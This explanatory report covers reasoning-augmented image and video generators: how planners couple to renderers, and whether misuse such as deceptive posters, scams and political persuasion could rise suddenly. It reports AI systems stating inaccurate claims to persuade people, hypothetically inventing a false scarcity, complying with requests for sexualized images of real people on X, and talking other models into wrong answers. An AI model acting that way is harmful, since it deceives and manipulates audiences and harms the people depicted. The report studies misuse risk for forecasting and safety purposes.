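# Reasoning-augmented media generators and the difficulty of forecasting when misuse becomes serious

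## What is a reasoning-augmented generator?

A media generator is a model that produces images, video, speech or music from a description or from other media. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning-augmented generator combines the two. The language model, acting as a planner, works out what the picture or clip should say and show and writes instructions, which the media generator renders. Consumers can already use such systems. OpenAI added a "thinking mode" to ChatGPT's image generator in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that by November people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, but this count does not separate images made with thinking from the rest.

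Adding a planner to a media generator matters for misuse because a misleading poster or fake news clip needs a convincing message as well as a convincing picture, and the planner can supply the message. One question is whether persuasive or deceptive output improves suddenly when a generator gains a planner, or gradually as the parts improve. Another is whether developers or regulators could foresee when misuse becomes serious.

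### What a generator does with a bare prompt

Many current image and video generators use diffusion, which Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*. In training, the method gradually adds noise to real images, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) covers several older families of generator and the extension to video, where the model must also keep motion and objects consistent from frame to frame.

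*Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, writes the whole process as y = G(c). A fixed generator G produces the output y from a condition c, which for most users is a line of text. If c leaves something out, the generator fills it in from patterns in its training data.

Developers train generators on fully specified prompts, but real requests tend to be short and assume background knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "context gap" in *Qwen-Image-Agent*. In *GenDAG*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that describes melted remnants on a lawn, including stones and a scarf, and asks for the scene before the melting. A person would think of a snowman, but the image generator Qwen-Image-2.1 drew the melted scene instead.

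A reasoning model can close this gap by writing out the inference that stones, a scarf and melting indicate a snowman, then giving the generator a prompt that asks for a snowman. Developers have connected reasoning models to generators in three main ways.

### A planner in front of the generator

The simplest coupling changes only the generator's input. Promptist, an early system in Huang and colleagues' survey, learned to reword prompts to produce better-looking images while preserving the user's meaning. In another, LLM-grounded Diffusion, a language model lists the objects in a scene and assigns each a bounding box, and an unmodified diffusion model follows that layout. In both systems, planning finishes before rendering starts.

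ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released on April 21, 2026, has a thinking mode that works from a short request. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the model researches the prompt, plans the composition and reasons about how the elements relate in space before it generates the image, and it can search the web as it does so. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* adds that it can then verify its own outputs. One request can return up to eight images that share characters and objects and build on one another, so a user can ask for a storyboard or a whole campaign at once. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) quotes the company describing this as a move "from rendering to strategic design". At launch, only paying subscribers could use thinking mode, while everyone else got an instant mode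 without the reasoning.

Thinking adds more when the request leaves more for the model to decide. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* tested both modes on a long, exact prompt for an image of a horse riding an astronaut. Both handled it well, and the thinking version's image just looked more like a real photograph. The prompt left the model little to decide, though this is only one prompt.

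### A language model wired into the renderer

A planner can also pass the generator something richer than text. GPT-4o's image generation, released in March 2025, was an early step toward this. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3 models were separate image generators, but its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the new capability as "embedded natively" in the language model, so that image generation could use everything the model had learned. However, GPT-4o did not yet have a separate reasoning stage before generating an image.

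OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 has no account of how the plan reaches the renderer. For a published design one can look at Jiao, Lin and colleagues, in *ThinkGen*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference. ThinkGen has two parts, a language model that also accepts images (about 8 billion parameters) and a diffusion renderer (about 4 billion). It works as follows:

1. The language model receives the request and writes out its reasoning. For a "spooky night" when children dress up and collect sweets, it infers Halloween, a night scene and bags of candy.
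2. It closes the reasoning with a marker and writes a final instruction, in this case a detailed description of a street with costumed children and glowing pumpkins.
3. A small module throws the reasoning away and keeps the instruction. What it keeps is the language model's internal activations for those words, from its last two layers, and not only the words themselves.
4. The module attaches some learned filler values, which help when the instruction is very short, and a single linear layer converts the result into a form the renderer accepts.
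5. The renderer turns noise into an image under that condition.

Jiao and colleagues train the two parts to fit each other in two stages. They first freeze the renderer and have the language model write several instructions for the same request. The renderer generates an image from each instruction, always starting from the same noise, and an automatic scorer grades the images. Training then shifts the language model toward instructions whose images score above the group's average. In the second stage, they freeze the language model and train the renderer in a similar way.

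With reasoning switched on, ThinkGen's score on WISE, a test of 1,000 prompts that require world knowledge, rose from 0.55 to 0.76. On RISEBench, which tests image edits that require reasoning, it rose from 3.6 to 13.0. On GenEval, where the prompts state plainly which objects go where, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. When Jiao and colleagues trained the renderer on 10,000 reasoning examples, the WISE score rose by only 0.03. Training the language model on the same examples instead raised it by 0.19. So the gain seems to come from the language model, which acts as the planner, and it appears mainly on tasks that require knowledge or reasoning.

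### An outside agent with a set of tools

The planner and the generators are most loosely coupled when they are separate products. A language model acts as an agent that receives a goal, splits it into subtasks, picks a tool for each, writes the tool's instructions, and collects the resulting files. *A Versatile Multimodal Agent for Multimedia Content Generation* (2026) describes an agent with a library of tools that generate, edit and retrieve images, video, audio, speech and text. In *FRAMEWORKERS* (2026), a system for video production, a "Director" agent keeps a running list of tasks and chooses the next one based on the request, the material already made and the results so far. Researchers have built such agents specifically for persuasive video, including *CogenPVG* (2026).

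Consumers can do something similar with products they already have. Adobe offers connectors that let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude operate its creative tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The renderer doesn't have to come from a leading laboratory either. Bai and colleagues put an agent on top of open image models and report performance comparable to GPT-Image-2 (the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0) and Google's Nano Banana Pro. A capable combination can therefore exist even if no company has released it as a product.

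These designs overlap, and Huang and colleagues propose sorting systems instead by the latest decision the controller can still change. Some controllers only prepare the generator's input, and ThinkGen belongs in this group despite its complex architecture. Others choose which tool runs, revise a draft after looking at it, or apply lessons from one job to the next. Most of the growth since 2025 has been in systems that revise, which have a critic loop, where a model judges a draft and sends it back. Huang and colleagues warn that a system that makes many drafts and keeps the best can look as if it is correcting its mistakes when it is only selecting.

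### One poster, made twice

Suppose a volunteer at a town clinic types "make a poster for our vaccination day" and nothing else.

A bare generator will probably return something that looks like a health poster, with a nurse, a bandaged arm and a cheerful headline. The date and place will be missing or invented, because they are in neither the prompt nor the training data. To get a usable poster, the volunteer has to supply the facts, wording and layout, check the result, and try again.

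The planned version here follows Qwen-Image-Agent, whose steps Zhang and colleagues describe. The planner first lists the information it needs: when and where the event is, who can come, and what the clinic's logo looks like. It uses web search for facts that change or must be exact, image search for the logo, and the language model's own reasoning for common sense. If the volunteer mentioned earlier that most patients are retired, the planner can take that from the conversation. It then writes a long prompt that specifies the subject, layout, style and text, and the generator renders the image. A second model checks the image against a list of requirements, such as the correct date and the presence of the logo. Any failures go into the next prompt, for up to three rounds in Zhang and colleagues' main test.

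| Decision | With a bare generator | With a planned one |
|---|---|---|
| Date, place, opening hours | The user supplies them | The planner looks them up |
| Whom the poster addresses | The user, if anyone | The planner infers it |
| What reason it gives for coming | The user, if anyone | The planner chooses it |
| Headline and wording | The user, or the generator improvises | The planner writes them |
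| Picture and layout | Mostly the generator | The planner specifies, the generator renders |
| Whether a draft is good enough | The user | The critic loop first, then the user |

Users can still make any of these decisions themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), which announced the September successor to Images 2.0, includes a "Poster" template where people add the information and style. But the decisions in the rows about audience and reasons matter most for persuasion, and a person who wanted a dishonest poster could leave them to the generator just as easily.

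Zhang and colleagues measured how much the extra steps help on a benchmark of 730 requests, using a score based on how often an image met every item on its checklist. The same renderer scored 17.4 out of 100 alone and 45.4 with the agent. Removing web search lowered the full system's score to 34.3, removing reasoning lowered it to 35.1, and removing the critic loop lowered it only to 42.1. Using a weaker planner lowered it to 27.8, and using a weaker renderer lowered it to 28.3. The team built the benchmark along with the agent and filled it with requests that need planning, so the 28-point gain is a generous estimate for everyday use. On WISE-Verified, an existing test of world knowledge, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.90. These scores measure whether an image is correct, not whether it achieves its purpose, such as a poster bringing people to a clinic.

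### Models, systems and misuse

A model is a trained network, such as the renderer that turns a prompt into pixels. A system is everything that acts together when someone makes a request: the renderer, the planner, the search tool, the filters and the interface. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company's public account of its tests and safeguards, describes a safety classifier that screens the request and a separate reasoning model that checks the inputs and the finished picture. It also reports that prompts written to elicit forbidden images succeeded less often, even before filtering, when thinking mode was on. A test of the renderer alone would miss all of these effects. Han and colleagues caution against the reverse mistake of crediting each component with what a combined pipeline achieved.

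Persuasion, manipulation and deception also need to be distinguished. Persuasion is changing what people think or do through communication, and researchers usually measure it as the average change against a control group, in percentage points. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. If the clinic's poster gives the true date and a sound reason to come, it persuades. If it says that only twenty doses remain when the clinic has thousands, it deceives. If it uses a frightening picture to stop people from weighing the matter, it manipulates, even if every word on it is true. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply when a planner is involved, because a planner told to raise attendance might invent the shortage without the volunteer asking for it, and it is not obvious whose intention should count.

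A misuse threshold is a level of capability or harm at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. OpenAI has one called "High" for biological risk. When it tested Images 2.0 by prompting it for infographics on making dangerous substances, a bioweapons expert judged that a few of the images were accurate enough to potentially help a novice, and the company applied the safeguards for a High model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the newer image models stayed below the threshold, though the company kept the safeguards as a precaution. The framework behind these decisions tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

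## What would count as a sudden jump, and how could coupling cause one?

A sudden jump is a change in an outcome that is far larger than its earlier trend would predict. For a reasoning-augmented generator, the outcome could be the system's score on a test, its effect on an audience, or the amount of harm in the world. Any one of these can jump while the other two move smoothly, so it's hard to assess a claim that misuse will arrive suddenly without knowing which outcome it refers to.

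### Scores, audiences and harm

Test scores jump most easily, because many tests turn a gradual quality into a pass or a fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model's underlying ability z grows slowly with model size, and the test score is 1 if z is above a cutoff τ and 0 if it isn't. The score therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when z passes τ. Suppose each version of a video generator is slightly more lifelike than the last, and a version passes a test if judges mistake its clips for real footage more than half the time. Five versions in a row might fail and the sixth pass, while ordinary viewers notice only another small improvement.

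A model's effect on an audience can change even if the model stays the same. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models argued with people over text about British policy issues. In one condition, a prompt and an added delay held the AI to the length and speed of a human debater, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without that limit, its effect on people's attitudes was 4.2 percentage points larger. A test of the model's knowledge would have missed this difference, which came from how much the model could write.

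A smooth change in attitudes can have an abrupt consequence. In a two-way race, a gain of 0.3 points would win the election for a candidate with 49.8% of the vote, but would not change the result for a candidate with 40%.

Harm can also jump because a product makes an existing kind of abuse easier. In December 2025, xAI gave Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, a feature for editing images. Users could alter a photo of a real person by typing "put her in a bikini", as AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that, over a period of only days, 1.8 million of the resulting posts contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, also included men and children and put the total at just over three million.

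Apps and websites that undress people in photos existed before Grok was integrated into X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the picture in private, and then post it somewhere else. Each step took some effort. After the integration, an abuser could do all of this with one public reply on X.

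Fontana and colleagues later sampled about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had made an image, and found that about 3% produced non-consensual intimate imagery. They counted only cases where a user asked for such an image of a real person and Grok complied. The January estimates covered sexualized imagery more broadly, so comparing the two can't establish how far the abuse fell.

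### Eight steps in a row

Coupling a generator to a planner lets a system attempt longer jobs, which have more steps that can fail. Say the town clinic wants a short video instead of a poster. The system has to find the facts, choose an audience, choose an argument, write a script, plan the shots, render the pictures, produce a voice and edit everything together. If one failure spoils the video, and each of the eight steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the video succeeds with probability p⁸.

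| Reliability of each step | All eight steps succeed | Number of steps at which success falls to half | All eight succeed, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17% | about 3 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 66% | about 14 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 92% | about 69 | 99.9% |

A seemingly modest rise in the reliability of each step, from 0.80 to 0.95, almost quadruples the share of usable videos. That share rises steeply but continuously. If reliability rose slowly over three years, monthly tests would show steady growth, while tests of only the first and last versions would show a jump.

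The third column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its reliability on each step. As p approaches 1, this number grows faster and faster, so small gains in reliability allow much longer jobs.

The last column adds an idealised critic that catches every failed step and allows one more try. A step then fails only if both tries fail, so a reliability of 0.80 becomes 0.96. Success on the whole video rises from 17% to 72%, even though neither the planner nor the renderer has improved. This is one way coupling can cause a jump on the day a company switches it on.

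Real chains are less regular than this. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete even four steps in one go, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. Adding reasoning produced a large jump here, but in a task where one wrong sum ruins the total. A weak argument in the clinic's video wouldn't necessarily ruin the other seven steps.

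### Twenty drafts and one critic

A system can also make many drafts and keep the best. If each draft independently has a 5% chance of being good, the chance that at least one of twenty is good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The user gets that benefit only if the critic can tell good drafts from bad ones. A critic that picks at random delivers a good draft 5% of the time, the same as if the system had made only one.

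Most critics fall somewhere in between. Suppose a critic accepts every good draft and one in ten bad drafts, and the system delivers the first draft that passes. Because bad drafts are so much more common, the user gets a good one only about 33% of the time.

Experiments with language models show the same gap. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the chance that at least one attempt was correct rose past 95% as the number of attempts grew, but the methods for picking an answer stopped improving at around 100 attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Even when attempts were free, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, because each new one was another chance to accept a wrong answer.

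Drafts from the same planner may not be independent either. If the planner misinterprets the request, all twenty drafts may share the mistake, and the 64% figure is too high. Running the critic again doesn't necessarily help, since it may repeat the same error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes both kinds of correlation in its model of how to divide computing power between drafting and checking.

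*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that, in general, more samples give a critic no new information about which sample is good. The critic needs a separate signal, such as a test that the output must pass. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that reliable signals exist in only a few areas, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

A critic can compare the date on a clinic's poster with the date on its website, but it can't look up whether the poster will persuade anyone. So critic loops should improve accuracy and polish before they improve persuasiveness. A scammer could get around this by sending out several versions and keeping the one that brings in the most money, but that requires an audience and time.

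### Bottlenecks and interaction effects

A third mechanism is the removal of a bottleneck. If a video is only as good as the weaker of its plan and its rendering, each scored out of ten, then a system with a renderer at 9 and a planner at 3 produces videos that score 3. Improving the renderer to 10 leaves that score at 3, while improving the planner to 9 raises it to 9. Years of progress in rendering could therefore have little visible effect until someone connects a better planner.

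*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes several techniques that language models could not use until they were large enough. Prompting a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. That threshold has since fallen. Reasoning already helps ThinkGen's planner, which is less than a tenth of that size.

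Real systems may have more than one bottleneck. Qwen-Image-Agent, for example, lost about as much from a weaker planner as from a weaker renderer.

To measure whether two components do more together than separately, one needs four results. With A as the planner and B as the media generator, the interaction effect is

Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

where Y is whatever outcome the experiment measures. Suppose a plain notice raises attendance at the clinic by 1 percentage point. The same notice with a generated picture raises it by 3, a planner's well-argued text by 4, and a planned poster with both by 9. If the effects simply added up, the poster would raise attendance by 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points. The interaction effect is the remaining 3, or 9 − 3 − 4 + 1. (In persuasive video, *CogenPVG* credits factual evidence and emotional force acting together for its high ratings.)

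Planning and rendering can interact without causing a sudden jump. If the outcome is the quality of the plan multiplied by the quality of the rendering, and both rise slowly from 0.5 to 0.6, the four combinations of starting and final quality give 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.36. The interaction is positive, at 0.01, but the outcome rises without a jump. The interaction also depends on the scale, and disappears if the experimenter takes logarithms of the four results. A jump can happen without an interaction too, for example if a renderer suddenly improves and adds the same amount to the outcome with or without a planner.

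Coupling a planner to a renderer can cause a sudden jump when a company releases the combination all at once. Planners and renderers may have improved gradually for years, but a user who gets access to ChatGPT's thinking mode gets the full effect of combining them in one day. Whether that counts as a discontinuous jump depends on how the gain compares with the usual gain between releases. The change is more gradual for the public as a whole because OpenAI first offered the mode only to paying subscribers.

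### When misuse starts to pay

Someone who makes deceptive media for money will do it only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) define the value of a cyberattack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing it. Tailoring an attack to each victim used to take too much human work, so most criminals used the same attack on everyone. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) applies a similar rule to phishing, where criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. It counts the phisher's time as a cost.

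This rule can turn a small change in cost into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a personalised fake video earns $1,000 from one target in a thousand, or $1 per target on average. If each video costs $1.10 to make, a profit-seeking swindler makes none. If the cost falls to 90 cents, each extra target brings in an average profit of 10 cents, so the swindler has a reason to send as many as possible. A planner could cause that drop by doing the research and writing that a person used to do.

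*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) finds a break-even point of this sort in a simulation of scammers and AI decoys that pose as victims to waste the scammers' time. The average scam operation stayed profitable until decoys made up nearly 60% of its targets, and lost money beyond that. The break-even point depended on the assumptions, but the outcomes on either side of it differed greatly.

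Swindlers differ in their skill, their other ways of making money and their fear of arrest. They would reach break-even at different times, so total fraud would probably rise steeply but not all at once. The rise would be sharpest where many people face the same obstacle and a single product removes it for all of them, as Grok did on X, where the obstacle was mostly effort.

Cheap persuasion doesn't guarantee a surge, because the persuader still has to reach people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They still judged that chatbots posed little threat to democracies at the time, because campaigns can easily buy more advertising but can't easily get many voters to talk to a chatbot.

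### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3's score on a set of short arithmetic problems stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

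In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a paper from the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed apparent jumps in ability to the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument uses the same arithmetic as the eight-step video. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability of about pᴸ, though they acknowledge that the digits aren't really independent. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can therefore show a jump even when p has risen smoothly.

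"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. The researchers rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong digits, and the jump became a steady slope. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

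Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading also imposes a cutoff. When they gave credit for the probability a model placed on the right option, the jumps they examined disappeared.

Later results support parts of both positions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues in which some abilities appeared only once a model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when measured with continuous metrics.

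Zhao, Qin and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups. Some models could add numbers longer than any they had trained on, and the others mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a jump wherever the result happened to switch groups.

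Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on text that included multiple-choice exam questions. The runs still fell into two groups under a continuous metric, so the scoring hadn't created the split. In the addition experiments, however, the split appeared abruptly once models reached a minimum size. This was a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

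In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. They also describe cases where many parts of a model improved gradually but their combined effect appeared suddenly. Conversely, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found many abrupt changes during training that disappear when researchers average everything into a single curve.

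This makes individual abilities hard to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

These studies are about single models that are made larger or trained for longer, while coupling joins models that are already trained, so the results don't show that a coupled system will jump. They do suggest checking an apparent jump by giving partial credit and repeating the test with different seeds. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark needs partial credit because its score is based on how often an image met every item on a list. If the score were exactly that share, and each list had eight independent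 items, the rise from 17.4 to 45.4 would mean that success on a single item went from about 80% to 91%, which is a real improvement but looks much less like a new ability.

### Why persuasion might not jump

Even if a system's abilities jump, its effect on people may not, because people's attitudes limit what any message can do. The best evidence comes from text. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested messages from 24 language models of very different sizes on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and once a model does that every time, it has little left to gain.

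The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found much larger effects in conversation, but again with diminishing returns. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of factual claims in a conversation. The AI made about 12 claims when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies and about 37 when they didn't, and this tripling came with about 4 extra percentage points of persuasion. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

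Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing attitudes and limited attention have historically held back lasting changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. A better planner can choose a better argument, but it can't give the audience more time or make them care about the subject. On this view, coupling should produce diminishing gains in persuasion rather than a sudden jump.

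This argument works well for political attitudes but less well for misuse in general. The curve describes written claims, and adding pictures or a voice might shift the whole curve instead of moving people along it. Deceiving people also doesn't require overcoming their attitudes. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter asking for bail money already wants to help her, so the caller only needs him to believe one false thing until the transfer goes through.

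## Does better reasoning make a language model more persuasive?

Experiments on text isolate the planner's contribution, which is the argument. The largest experiments, which used human audiences, show that developers can make a language model more persuasive by enlarging it, training it differently or telling it to use more facts. Researchers have tested the effect of reasoning much less, and mostly by having language models try to persuade each other.

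### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with language models about politics. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for up to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues.

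| What the researchers changed or compared | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the best of 12 or more replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
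| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers had trained them for conversation in the same way, but size was a poor predictor among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which probably took over five times as much computing power to train, moved them by 10.5. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o seem to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict text. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times more of it to get a similar gain of 3.5 points through size.

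Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, both in relative terms. The most effective of the eight prompts was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. Two prompts based on the psychology of persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One of them was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values.

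The researchers gave models details such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their view, but no method of personalising arguments with these details increased persuasion by more than one point. A planner may therefore gain little by tailoring a political argument to its audience.

### A critic that had learned from people

One of the post-training methods works much like a critic loop. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one.

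Open models gained 2.3 points from having a critic choose among their drafts, on top of a 7.3-point gain. Commercial models gained 0.6 points on top of 9.8, possibly because their drafts were more alike and left the critic less to choose from. With the critic's help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

So a critic loop can improve persuasion as well as accuracy, if someone has already recorded how thousands of people responded to similar messages.

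### More claims, and more false ones

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more facts, or claims that looked like facts. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions in the experiment, and 75% among commercial models.

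The critic seems to have done more than add claims. With it, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would raise persuasion by about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The 0.3 figure may not carry over exactly from prompts to critics, but the gap still suggests that the critic picked better replies, not just ones with more claims.

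An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make up information lowered its accuracy a little further without making it more persuasive.

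Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Someone who asks a planner only for a persuasive message could therefore get a false one without wanting it.

### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told which kind of partner they had. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, and AI beat them by 8.2 points. It beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI beat them by 4.6 points, even though they chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and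 competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but this lead fell to zero when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

Without the limit, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. That left little time for step-by-step reasoning beforehand, so the AI's lead probably didn't depend on it.

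Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead to the number of claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the logarithm of that number explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

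The comparison with the coached debaters fits this explanation less well. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The speed-limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been several points more persuasive. The debaters' individual claims seem to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or responded more closely to the other person, and a planner might learn to do the same.

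Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders were less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two directly and found almost no difference on average, but the results varied a lot. Message length could explain some of this variation, since an AI may have no advantage when it writes no more than a person does.

### How long the effect lasts

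In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, after five to ten months, AI's effect had faded to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

AI also persuaded people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, an AI fundraiser raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations. A political campaign would need to repeat its message because the effect fades, but a scammer only needs the effect to last until the victim pays.

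### Gradual, with some steps

Persuasion rises smoothly with the size of the model and the number of claims, with diminishing returns from both. Some other gains were abrupt. The newer GPT-4o gained 3.5 points with no change in size, and removing the speed limit in 2026 added 4.2 points. Forecasters who extrapolated from computing power alone would have expected persuasion to rise but missed the improvement in GPT-4o.

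These steps are large compared with the trend, but each is a few points. In the first two 2026 studies, AI moved people by 13.9 points on average, less than the 15.9 points that the 2025 experiments had estimated for the best combination of settings. This comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but it gives no sign that newer models were much more persuasive. The 2026 conversations ended in May, so they don't cover models released since.

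### Thinking aloud and thinking in private

Unlike these experiments, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) switched reasoning on and off, with language models as both persuaders and audience. One model answered a multiple-choice exam question correctly, and a second model tried to talk it into a particular wrong answer. Some persuaders could work with or without a reasoning stage, and the researchers could show the audience the written reasoning or hide it.

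Passing on the reasoning raised the success rate by 21 percentage points on average. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other material.

| What the persuader's message contained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The argument alone | 46.3% |
| The argument and the model's reasoning | 65.8% |
| The argument and meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| The argument and random text of the same length | 61.6% |
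| The argument and its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| The argument and another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

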